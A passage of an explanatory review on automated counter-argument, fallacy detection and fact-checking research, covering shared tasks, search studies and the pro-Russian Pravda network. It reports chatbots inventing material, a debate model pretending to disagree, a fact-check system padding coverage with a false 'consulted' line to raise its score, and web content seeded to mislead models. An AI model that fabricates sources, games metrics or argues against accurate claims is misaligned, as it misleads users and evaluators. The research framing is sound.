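Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, reproduce an exchange from the competition in which a simulated user defends an established fact, "The Earth is not flat." The user accuses the system of holding a "flat Earth perspective" and answers that plenty of scientific evidence, such as space photography, shows that the planet is an oblate spheroid (a slightly flattened ball). The first of the ten arguments the system retrieved, that pictures from outer space show the Earth isn't flat, supports the user.

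GPT-4.1 then wrote a reply that begins as if to disagree, with the remark that some people consider two-dimensional images insufficient proof. The rest of the reply supports the user, citing nautical and aerospace measurements, and the different stars visible from the two hemispheres, as further evidence that the Earth is a spheroid.

The official annotators marked all four criteria as failed because the system had argued the user's own position, but six language models that the Georgia Tech team used as judges marked all four as met.

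The annotators applied the definition of Relation, which requires a contrary stance. Their verdict on Quantity is also reasonable, since the reply never seriously attacks the user's claim. But stance alone does not explain why the reply failed Quality. The baseline failed Relation in 68% of its replies and still passed Quality in all of them, so the annotators did not normally treat a reply on the wrong side as ungrounded. They may have failed this reply on Quality because they found nothing about stars or aerospace measurements in the other retrieved arguments.

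The six judges were answering different questions. The team's judging prompt defines relation as direct relevance to the original argument and does not require the reply to oppose it. It defines quality as sound reasoning and claims that are "accurate, credible, and well-supported by appropriate evidence". The prompt includes the issue, the user's argument and the reply, but not the retrieved arguments, so the judges could not have checked whether the reply followed from them. The flat-Earth reply deserves good marks by the prompt's definitions.

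The annotators' verdict therefore measures whether the system did its job as an opponent, while the judges' verdict measures whether a language model rated the reply as relevant, clear and believable. The judges came closer to assessing truth, but they relied on what the models had learned in training, which could be wrong about less famous facts.

The six matching votes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Across all the debates, the two Claude judges' scores correlated at 0.84 on average, and the two GPT judges' scores at 0.77. Miyaguchi and Johnston conclude that such agreement may reflect shared model behaviour rather than independent confirmation. They recommend that future competitions give separate scores for factual accuracy, support from evidence, validity of reasoning and usefulness in debate. The flat-Earth reply would then score well on accuracy and badly on usefulness, while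 a fluent argument for a flat Earth might do the opposite.

In their presentation of the results, *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)*, the organisers (Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, 2025) report similar behaviour elsewhere. They give the flat Earth as an example of claims that are "too hard to argue", and report that some systems admitted defeat with "you are right" while others pretended to disagree but argued for the user's position. When the user's claim is accurate, "you are right" is the best answer a system could give, but it fails Relation.

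The main safeguard for accuracy in these debates was that the language models sometimes failed to oppose an accurate claim. The scoring penalises that failure, so optimising a system for its score would train it to stop conceding.

### A debate exercise, with and without the label

The organisers have a good defence. Arguing an assigned position is a normal teaching exercise, and a practice opponent who concedes at once is useless. A student who has to defend a round Earth against a stubborn opponent may learn the evidence for the first time. Kiesel and colleagues cite psychological research showing that arguing in conversation improves people's skills and can improve their essays. The student knows that the opponent is playing a role, and the competition used simulated users, so the systems misled nobody. Some of the claims in the task's data, such as that school uniforms are good, are also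 matters of opinion.

This defence works less well for the task's other stated purpose, supporting users in "forming or confirming opinions". Someone forming an opinion needs to know how strong the opposing case is. A system that has to oppose every claim can't show this, because it argues against an established fact as readily as against a doubtful policy, which can create false balance.

The replies don't indicate that they are part of an exercise. The Georgia Tech prompt describes the model as a debate partner who helps users sharpen their arguments, but users don't see the prompt. It also requires clear, assertive statements without citations or rhetorical questions. If a developer put the same system behind a search box, or a user pasted its reply into a comment thread, readers would see up to 60 words of confident prose with no source to check.

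Some readers would probably believe it. Kiesel and colleagues, in the background to a different Touché task on advertising, cite research in which users of conversational search engines were highly confident in both correct and incorrect answers. The debating experiments can't show how often this would happen, because no real people took part as users. A notice on each reply saying that the system must disagree would help, but people could copy the reply without it.

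### Fallacy detection

A developer could also check each reply before the user sees it, for example by using fallacy detection to look for errors in reasoning. Touché (2026) announced four tasks for the following year, including a new one on fallacies but not the debating task.

In Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), systems must decide whether an argument from Reddit is fallacious and, if so, which of eight fallacies it commits. One is hasty generalisation, which the task page illustrates with a commenter who concludes that the whole Honda brand is overrated because a friend's Honda died and their own had transmission trouble. Others include slippery slopes and misplaced appeals to authority, tradition or popular opinion. The organisers chose sound arguments that resemble one of the fallacies, such as a legitimate appeal to an authority, so that a system can't succeed only by recognising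 the topic or tone.

The official results from Touché (2026) average two F1 scores, one for fallacies and one for sound arguments. The F1 score for fallacies combines the share of fallacies a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best system scored 0.807 out of 1 on the main detection task. It missed 22% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments.

Scores reached 0.957 when systems could use versions of the comments that the organisers had rewritten knowing the correct labels. The rewritten Honda comment, for example, calls the two broken cars "all the proof anyone needs". The lower figure is the relevant one, because a deployed system would never have comments rewritten by someone who already knew the answer.

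Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that even ordinary scores on such tests are misleading. An appeal to a climate scientist and an appeal to a talk-show host follow the same pattern of reasoning, but the second is a fallacy because the host is not a qualified expert. The researchers suspected that detectors recognise the pattern without checking whether the arguer has used it properly.

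To test this, they had a language model write sound arguments that use the same patterns as known fallacies. Human annotators accepted 67 of 72 sampled arguments as valid. A detector trained on CoCoLoFa, a collection of news comments, wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound comments in that collection but 58.9% of the new arguments. It also flagged 26.2% of the lookalike arguments in Touché's task.

The researchers also wrote arguments on the same topics with different patterns. The detector labeled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new pattern and 0.4% with the original fallacy, which is good evidence that it was tracking the pattern.

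Better models and better training both help. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, flagged 37.6% of the new arguments and 24.1% of the ordinary ones, but it flagged more of the ordinary ones when the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious. Singh (2026) trained a detector on 703 pairs of nearly identical arguments, one valid and one fallacious, which cut its false alarms on Reddit material from 64% to 26.7%.

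False alarms are a particular problem for accurate rebuttals, which often rely on experts. Singh and colleagues found that their detector labelled a real comment citing the scientific consensus on climate change as a fallacious appeal to the majority. A filter built on that detector could remove a good correction.

The same filter would let many false rebuttals through, because none of Touché's eight labels is for a false premise. A reply to the claim that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism might read, "Officials altered the data in every study that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Altered data can't show that a vaccine is safe. So those studies don't show that MMR is safe." The conclusion follows from the premises, and the reply's only flaw is that its first premise is false, so even a perfect detector for the eight fallacies would accept it. An invented expert would be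 equally hard to catch, since the argument looks the same whether or not the expert exists.

### Questions in place of counter-arguments

In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) suggest a bigger change, which is to have a language model ask questions about an argument instead of writing a rebuttal. Their reasons are that models often lack up-to-date knowledge, that they make things up, and that people don't always agree on what is true. A system that only asks questions does not need to supply facts.

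The idea comes from Walton's work on common patterns of argument, each of which has a set of critical questions that a careful listener should ask. If someone argues that you can skip sunscreen today because a Dr. Smith says nobody needs it in May, the listener might ask whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what exactly the doctor said. The researchers count a question as valid if its answer could make the argument less acceptable.

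Researchers had two models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, write 495 questions about 21 passages from political debates. Only 137 of the questions, or 28%, were both relevant and valid. Some of the rest criticised positions the speaker did not hold, and others could have applied to any argument. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers set aside questions they could not match to an argument already marked in the passage.

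Later models did better. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected almost 5,000 questions about 220 passages and had journalists and fact-checkers label each as useful, unhelpful or invalid. They tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. The best on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57% of the time. They say these scores are probably too low, because their automatic method counted questions without a close match in the collection as not useful.

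A 2025 competition used the same data and had each system write three questions for each of 34 passages. According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), a paper by the winning team, each new question took the label of the most similar reference question if their cosine similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise a person judged it. The human judges are hard to replace, because when Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked language models to label questions without references, the models' agreement with people was close to chance. A debating system would have the same difficulty screening its own questions.

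Questions have an advantage when the user's claim is accurate, because a question does not have to assert anything false. The labelling rules exclude questions that introduce concepts missing from the original text. If a user submits NIST's account of the collapse and it doesn't mention explosives, "Who planted the explosives?" would be invalid.

Questions can spread doubt about accurate claims. A question is labelled useful if its answer could challenge an argument, regardless of what the answer actually is. "How did NIST estimate the temperature of the fires?" is a fair question with an answer, but a reader who sees only the question may assume that nobody knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied heavily on one template, "What evidence supports the claim that…?", which fits true and false claims equally well.

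A developer could instead direct the questions at the rebuttal. For the reply about altered vaccine data, the question "What evidence shows that officials altered the data?" targets the false premise that a fallacy detector would miss. Such questions would help most with rebuttals that offer no support for their main claim. They would help much less with a rebuttal that names an invented whistle-blower and quotes invented documents, because it would seem to answer them. To reject it, the reader would need evidence from outside the argument, which a system that only asks questions does not provide.

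## Fact-checking systems that search for refuting evidence

Fact-checking systems search for that outside evidence and must then reach a verdict. They can conclude that the claim is true, an answer that neither ArguAna nor the Touché debates allowed.

### One claim through the pipeline

CheckThat! is a yearly competition for fact-checking software. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence of steps it follows, which they modelled on the work of journalists. One false claim from the pandemic was that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. It would pass through the steps like this:

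1. **Detection.** The system decides whether the claim is worth checking. A factual claim about vaccines that many people share probably is.
2. **Matching.** The system searches existing fact-checks, because false claims keep coming back in new wording. If someone has already checked a post about vaccine makers wiping out sharks, most of the work is done.
3. **Evidence retrieval.** If nothing matches, the system searches for evidence, such as lists of vaccine ingredients.
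4. **Verdict.** A model reads the evidence and labels the claim true, false or something in between.
5. **Writing.** A model writes an article that explains the verdict and cites the evidence.

Two of these steps supply a verdict on whether the claim is true. In matching, the verdict comes from whoever wrote the stored fact-check, and in the fourth step it comes from the model. The searches look for relevant texts, much as the ArguAna systems do.

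### The CheckThat! 2026 tasks

The 2026 competition tested parts of this pipeline separately. One task used social media posts that mention a scientific study without linking to it, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". Systems had to find the study among 10,000 papers. For each post, a system earned 1 point if it ranked the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and nothing if it ranked the paper lower.

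*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that placed first among 37 teams, averaging 0.763 across English, German and French. An embedding search picks 100 papers, a reranker reorders them, and a large language model chooses the one in the top ten that best supports the claim. In development, the reranker raised the average from 0.639 to 0.742, and the language model raised it to 0.765.

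The prompt in that last step asks whether the paper's abstract supports the claim, which helps when a post reports its study correctly. If the post misreports the study, the right paper may fail the check, even though such posts most need fact-checking. The published scores do not separate posts that report their study correctly from those that don't.

A second task covered claims that contain numbers or dates. Systems received a claim, some evidence and several chains of reasoning written by a language model, and had to rank the reasoning and give a verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, report that their best English system, which was not the winning entry, had F1 scores of 0.89 on false claims, 0.72 on true claims and 0.13 on claims with conflicting evidence. The lower score on true claims is worrying, and the system hardly ever recognised when the evidence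 conflicted.

The third task was to write the article. The organisers gave each system the claim, the correct verdict and the documents that professional fact-checkers had consulted. They scored articles on entailment (how far the text and a professional's article follow from each other), citation precision and recall, and coverage, the share of the supplied documents that the article cites. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), who reproduce the official results in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, came second of 11 teams. Truong and Tian (2026), whose paper is also called *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, came third.

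| Entry | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| Galat and Rizoiu (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| Truong and Tian (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The second-placed program copies one sentence from each document, puts "According to" and the name of the website in front, and adds an opening and a closing sentence. The score fell when Galat and Rizoiu had language models draft the whole article instead.

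Truong and Tian placed third almost entirely because of coverage. Their program leaves out documents that look empty or irrelevant, then adds a line to the article saying that these sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". The researchers acknowledge that they added the line to raise the score and that it reflects no real use of the sources. They did no better than the baseline on entailment, the measure that comes closest to testing whether an article makes the professionals' case.

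### Claims that nothing refutes yet

Automated systems have trouble finding evidence against the claim that COVID-19 vaccines would kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers took it up, no reliable source had denied it, because nobody had a reason to. The fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych measured how common this is. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that text-based systems could not handle, such as manipulated images. For the other 75, they identified the main way in which the fact-checkers had refuted the claim:

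- In 20 cases (26.7%), the fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim directly.
- In 49 cases (65.3%), they had to trace the claim to its source. In 35 of these, the source did not support the claim or the reasoning behind it was wrong. In the other 14, the source was not credible. For example, a story that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article.
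- In five cases, they rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it, and in one they relied on expert statements.

A system that searches with the wording of a claim can find only direct counter-evidence. One claim in the study was that the Biden administration would start spying on people's bank accounts in 2022. The text of a tax law refutes it, but only for a reader who knows that the claim is a misreading of that law. A current language model could probably guess this connection more often than the systems of 2022, but the guess would still need checking.

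The sample is small and comes from two American organisations, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the underlying reason is general: false stories spread most easily when people want information that reliable sources have not yet supplied.

Once fact-checkers publish an article refuting a claim, a system tested on that claim can find the article and copy its verdict. Researchers call this leakage. Finding existing fact-checks is useful in practice, and is the purpose of the matching step. In a test, however, it makes a system look able to refute new claims when it may only be able to look up published fact-checks.

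Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets. Ten contained real-world false claims, and in all ten the evidence was insufficient, leaked from fact-checks, or both. They also found that models trained on MultiFC, one of the largest of these datasets, relied on the leaked evidence.

Accurate claims can also lack supporting evidence. A newspaper's scoop has no independent confirmation on the day it appears, so a system that treats a lack of confirmation as refutation would reject it along with false claims.

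### AVeriTeC and hindsight

AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts and evidence from the web, was meant to be a test without this shortcut. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) checked how well this worked by removing evidence from fact-checking sites and trying to date the rest. Of the 2,232 pieces of evidence with a reliable date, 419 (19%) had appeared after the claim.

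Lu and Setiawan then asked Qwen3-14B, a language model, to judge 2,513 of the claims as true or false. It was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence known to have existed by the date of the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. Most of the 6-point gain came from the 54% of claims for which they could find no datable earlier evidence. Where earlier evidence existed, adding the rest raised accuracy by 3.1 points. They treat the 3.1 points as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight, since some of the undated pages may have been old enough to count.

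A model can also judge a claim correctly because its training data included the outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B the claims without evidence, first in full and then with people, places and dates hidden. The share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it labelled false rose from 85% to 94%. Hiding these details makes any claim harder to judge, but GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training data ends in 2017, did not show the same drop. Qwen3-14B most likely labelled true claims correctly when it had memorised them and otherwise answered "false".

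Defaulting to "false" lowers a model's accuracy only slightly on AVeriTeC, because most of the claims are false. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) calculates that a program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 66% of its 100-claim sample. The imbalance arises because fact-checkers choose claims they have reason to doubt. Fewer than 10% of the claims that PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct, according to Glockner and colleagues. Overall accuracy on such data is therefore a poor measure of how often a system would refute accurate claims. The default would do the most damage on breaking news, which is too recent to be in any model's training data.

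The competitions that followed AVeriTeC have dealt with parts of the problem. The 2025 edition used 1,000 new claims and a new score based on how much of the reference evidence a system recovers. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports a score of 0.33 for its system, against 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. Which system looks best at finding evidence depends heavily on the score used. On the older score, which compares evidence mainly by its wording, the baseline beat every entrant, with 0.50 against 0.41 for the eventual winner.

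The 2026 edition of the shared task, on claims that combine images and text, accepted only evidence published before the claim, but a model may still remember the claim from its training data. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data runs to January 2025 and that only 22 test claims are more recent. The organisers also warn that their labels are not absolute truth, since they reflect the evidence the annotators found and any biases of the annotators and journalists.

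### Rebuttals written from retrieved evidence

Some researchers skip the verdict step and assume that the post is false, as Anik, Song and colleagues (2025) did in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation*. Their system takes a Reddit post about COVID-19, flu or HIV and searches both a fixed collection of texts from the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization and the live web, through DuckDuckGo. Copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then summarise the evidence, write a reply and polish it.

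The researchers tested the system on 1,161 posts and scored each reply from 0 to 1. With a simple prompt and no retrieval, the model averaged 0.81 for factual accuracy. The fixed collection alone also gave 0.81, web search alone gave 0.83, and the full system reached 0.86. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across individual replies, which was about 0.2. On a separate set of tweets against COVID-19 vaccines, the full system scored 0.96, but a careful prompt without retrieval scored 0.94.

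Human judges saw a larger difference. When they compared how well the replies corrected the misinformation, they chose the full system's reply 47% of the time, the fixed collection's 32% and the web search's 21%.

A language model scored each reply's factual accuracy by comparing it with the retrieved evidence. Human raters largely agreed with the scores, but they measure faithfulness to that evidence more than truth. The system uses the post itself as the web query, so a search for a false claim can return pages that support it. However, Anik and colleagues filter the web results for accuracy, and the official texts provide a second check.

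These systems have less protection against an initial mistake in labelling a post as misinformation. Human annotators labelled 330 of the posts as misinformation, and a classifier trained on their labels added the other 831. The classifier's F1 score was 0.76, so it made a fair number of errors. If it labelled an accurate post as misinformation, the system would try to correct that post.

Systems that answer conspiracy theories can also either retrieve evidence or rely on the model's memory. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) tested memory alone by asking GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer 152 posts on X about subjects such as the "deep state" and chemtrails. Two of the researchers assessed the 456 replies and found that about 10% contained invented material, which was often hard to spot. Llama 3 and Mistral also frequently added hashtags such as "#QAnon",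 which would have helped spread the theories. Newer models probably invent less than these, which date from 2024, but the results are still a good argument for retrieval, because it gives readers real sources they can look up.

### Turning the pipeline round

All of these writing systems rely on someone to correctly identify the claim as false. The basic prompt in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh, 2025) includes the instruction "generate a strong counter-argument for the tweet", followed by the tweet's text. This prompt would work just as well on an accurate tweet, such as one from a health ministry.

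The CheckThat! writing task has a similar weakness, because the verdict is part of the input. Truong and Tian deliberately have their model write in support of it, which raised their mean score on a development set from 0.313 to 0.430, mostly through better citations. If an operator supplied the verdict "false" for an accurate claim, along with a few hand-picked documents, the same program could produce a well-cited debunk. Three of the competition's four measures concern citations, so they would be unlikely to expose the wrong verdict. Truong and Tian did not test wrong verdicts, and a model might not comply when the evidence plainly contradicts the verdict.

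Propagandists already publish imitation fact-checks without such tools. War on Fakes, a Telegram channel and multilingual website, appeared at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian officials promoted it. Its posts typically quote a report, label it a fake and give the supposed truth. When journalists showed the bodies of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha that April, War on Fakes called the scenes staged. UN human rights investigators later documented that Russian forces had unlawfully killed civilians there.

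In 2025 the Russian state news agency TASS and a Russian non-profit, ANO Dialog Regions, launched the Global Fact-Checking Network. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established body at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school.

An automatic matcher is vulnerable to imitation fact-checks. Suppose a user submits the accurate claim that Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha. An imitation fact-check quotes almost exactly this sentence to deny it, so the two texts have very similar embeddings. A genuine fact-check is more likely to quote the opposite claim, that the killings were staged. Because fact-checkers mostly examine claims they doubt, many accurate claims have no genuine fact-check, and the imitation may be the only page in the right format.

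Galat and Rizoiu found that the entailment measure at CheckThat! scores passages higher when they sound like professional fact-checks, whether or not their factual content matches. The measure grades articles rather than retrieving them, but a matcher trained on genuine fact-checks could easily learn the same bias. The competition could not have exposed this bias, since its writing task drew its material from genuine fact-checking organisations.

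### ClaimReview

Many matchers rely on ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that publishers add to the code of a web page. The labels identify the claim being checked, who made it, who checked it and the verdict. A program can read them without interpreting the article, which makes it easy to build a large database of fact-checks.

The publisher fills in every ClaimReview label, including the verdict. Anyone who runs a website can add valid markup to an article that rates NIST's account of the World Trade Center collapse as "False". The markup therefore shows only that the publisher presents the page as a fact-check.

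Platforms have added their own conditions. Google's rules for publishers have required a corrections policy, cited sources and a clear statement of the claim and conclusion, and have excluded political parties, campaigns and elected officials. In 2025 Google stopped showing ClaimReview labels in its ordinary search results but kept them in Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool. Meta's fact-checking programme was stricter, requiring certification by the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, a similar body. In 2025 Meta replaced the programme in the United States with notes written by users.

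A developer who collects ClaimReview pages directly from the web bypasses all these conditions. The markup looks the same whether or not a platform has accepted the publisher.

### Lists of approved publishers

The obvious safeguard is to search only publishers on an approved list. The best-known list is the International Fact-Checking Network's. Applicants must have a record of regular fact-checking, apply the same standards to all sides, disclose their sources, funding and methods, and correct their mistakes openly. No government or party may control their editorial work. An outside assessor reviews each application, the network's board decides, and members must renew their status.

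A matcher limited to this list would exclude War on Fakes, however closely its pages fit the query. A looser rule, such as accepting members of any fact-checking network with a code of principles, could let in those of the Russian network. The vetting covers how an organisation works, not whether each verdict is correct. This is reasonable, because nobody could recheck every article, but a matcher that copies members' verdicts also copies their errors.

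Lists of approved publishers work less well on topics those publishers have written little about. The system in *Beating Harmful Stereotypes Through Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) answers hate speech with evidence drawn only from 32,792 United Nations and European Union documents, all in English. These sources are authoritative, but they provide far less material for defending some groups than others. About 8,050 of the documents concern women, while 417 concern Muslims, 207 Jews and 186 LGBT people.

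Language is also a barrier, even when an approved source exists. When Schreieder and colleagues searched English-language papers by matching words, the search scored 0.43 on English posts but only 0.07 on German ones. Translating the German posts first raised the score to 0.28, and using an embedding model on the same translations raised it to 0.57. Better search can therefore find an English fact-check for a German reader, but it can't help with a local rumour that no approved publisher has investigated.

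Approved institutions can also be wrong, or too confident too early. Lu and Setiawan recall that Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea that the virus had escaped from a laboratory began to get serious attention. The new policy did not establish that the claim was true, but a system that had stored the earlier verdict would have kept rebutting the claim more confidently than the evidence now justified. Stored fact-checks therefore need dates and regular review.

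An approved list of publishers is still useful for the matching step, where the system repeats a verdict published by someone else. At the evidence step, the same list would exclude court records, local newspapers and the original tax law, which fact-checkers often need most. A sensible design would accept verdicts only from vetted publishers, search more widely for evidence, and show the reader where each piece of evidence came from. When neither search finds anything solid, the system should report that it found too little evidence for a verdict.

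## Web searches and chatbots used to check news stories

People who doubt a news story rarely have access to a fact-checking system. They search the web or ask a chatbot instead, and media-literacy campaigns encourage them to do so. They use these tools for counter-argument retrieval, to find out whether anyone has good grounds for disagreeing with the story, although neither tool was designed for that purpose.

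*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, run between late 2019 and late 2021, in which Americans who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them.

### Five experiments on searching

The researchers wanted stories so new that few fact-checkers could have covered them. Each day they took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. In most of the studies, they sent these articles to participants within one to three days of publication. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

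In study 1, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before rating. This raised the share of false stories rated true from roughly 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The table gives the percentage-point change in "true" ratings for all five studies. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Study | Design | False stories | All true stories | True, low-quality site | True, mainstream site |
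|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new stories | +5.7 | +7.2 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1* | +8.1 | −2.4* |
| 3 | As study 2, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | +11.5 | about 0* |
| 4 | As study 2, COVID-19 stories | +6.7 | +3.0* | +8.5 | about 0* |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +23.0 | +9.1 |

Of the people in study 2 who had correctly called a story false, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false story switched the other way. In studies 2 to 4, nobody rated a story a second time without being prompted to search, so the results include any effect of simply being asked again. Studies 1 and 5 compared separate groups and still found an increase in belief in false stories.

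Searching also raised belief in true stories, especially those from low-quality sites. This is a benefit, since a reader who distrusts an unfamiliar site can learn that better outlets are reporting the same thing. Belief in true mainstream stories had less room to rise, because 65% to 80% of ratings were already correct without a search. Belief in true stories rose more than belief in false ones in studies 1 and 5 but less in the other three, so it is unclear whether searching makes people better or worse at telling the two apart. Searching did not reduce belief in false stories in any of the five studies, although the campaigns promise that it will.

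The verdicts on the stories are also somewhat uncertain, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Aslett and colleagues rechecked four studies using only the false stories whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four.

### What the search results contained

Participants in Study 5 installed a browser extension that collected their queries, the top ten Google results and the pages they visited. The researchers looked up each news site's score from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, and counted sites scoring below 60 as unreliable.

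When people searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true stories. Belief in false stories rose among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those whose results came only from sites scoring above 85.

This pattern fits the idea that bad results mislead people but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the results at random. People with weaker digital skills tended to get worse results, and they may also be easier to convince.

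Search results depended heavily on the wording of the query. About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this gap arises because a search for a headline finds the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. Because so few people pasted the headline or address, most results pages with unreliable links probably came from queries in people's own words.

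### How a data void works

A data void is a search topic on which little reliable material exists, so that unreliable pages rank high. One false article in study 5, which claimed that COVID-19 restrictions could bring mass hunger to the United States, shows how a reader can fall into one:

1. **A new phrase.** The article called the coming hunger an "engineered famine", a term that reliable outlets are unlikely to use.
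2. **Copies.** Low-quality sites often reuse each other's stories, so the same phrase can soon appear on several of them.
3. **Silence elsewhere.** Fact-checks often take days or weeks, and most false stories never get one.
4. **A borrowed query.** A reader who wants to check the story types its phrase into a search engine, which looks for pages that match.
5. **False confirmation.** The results repeat the story, and the reader takes copies of one article for independent reports.

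None of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that used both words did. This is only one article, but it shows that a single word in a query can greatly change the results.

In study 3, the researchers expected that fact-checks might be available after several months, but searching raised belief in the same false stories almost as much as it had in the first days. Data voids also help explain this result, because a void remains if nobody ever writes a fact-check.

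### From an accurate report to a fringe rebuttal

Accurate reports are safer to search for, because several outlets usually cover a real event in similar words and a search for the headline finds their coverage. But rebuttals of accurate reports use different terms, and there can be a data void around those terms even when the event is well covered.

Suppose a reader sees an accurate report about food shortages with a comment underneath claiming that the famine is engineered. Wanting to be fair, the reader searches for "engineered famine" and gets the same results as someone who searched for that phrase after reading the false article. The search engine has returned counter-arguments to an accurate claim, though nobody designed it to do that. Similarly, a reader of the first reports from Bucha who searched for the word "staged" could have found the imitation fact-checks that denied the killings.

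Nobody in the five experiments searched in this way, so they don't measure how often it happens. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results, shows that searches can return such pages. It covers searches for 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, with each narrative worded both neutrally and as propaganda. Of the 2,183 pages kept, 15% came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda.

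Search engines can warn people when they find little credible material, and Google sometimes does. A warning suits a data void well because it shows readers that the evidence is missing and leaves the question open.

### When searching helps

Other experiments have found that searching reduces false beliefs. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

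A larger challenge comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They had 1,147 people in the UK use either a search engine or a chatbot to research two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). On a seven-point scale, agreement with false statements about the researched issues fell by 0.10 points among search engine users and 0.18 among chatbot users. Agreement with true statements rose in both groups. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two tools.

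These results conflict with those of Aslett and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Someone checking yesterday's viral article often has to start from a phrase that only unreliable sites use, but reliable sources have written about climate change for decades, so someone researching it does not. Searching probably helps with established subjects and can mislead people about new or obscure claims, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of claim in one experiment.

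### The Pravda network

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they can fall into data voids too. Much of the debate about this concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers excluded the network from its training data, says the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites publish nothing original, only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

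Some researchers think the network is aimed mainly at language models. They call this "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with false material so that models will learn it in training or find it when they search. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false narratives, had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* notes that NewsGuard did not disclose the results for each chatbot.

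Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. They put 13 prompts to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Of the same 416, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

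Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 5%:

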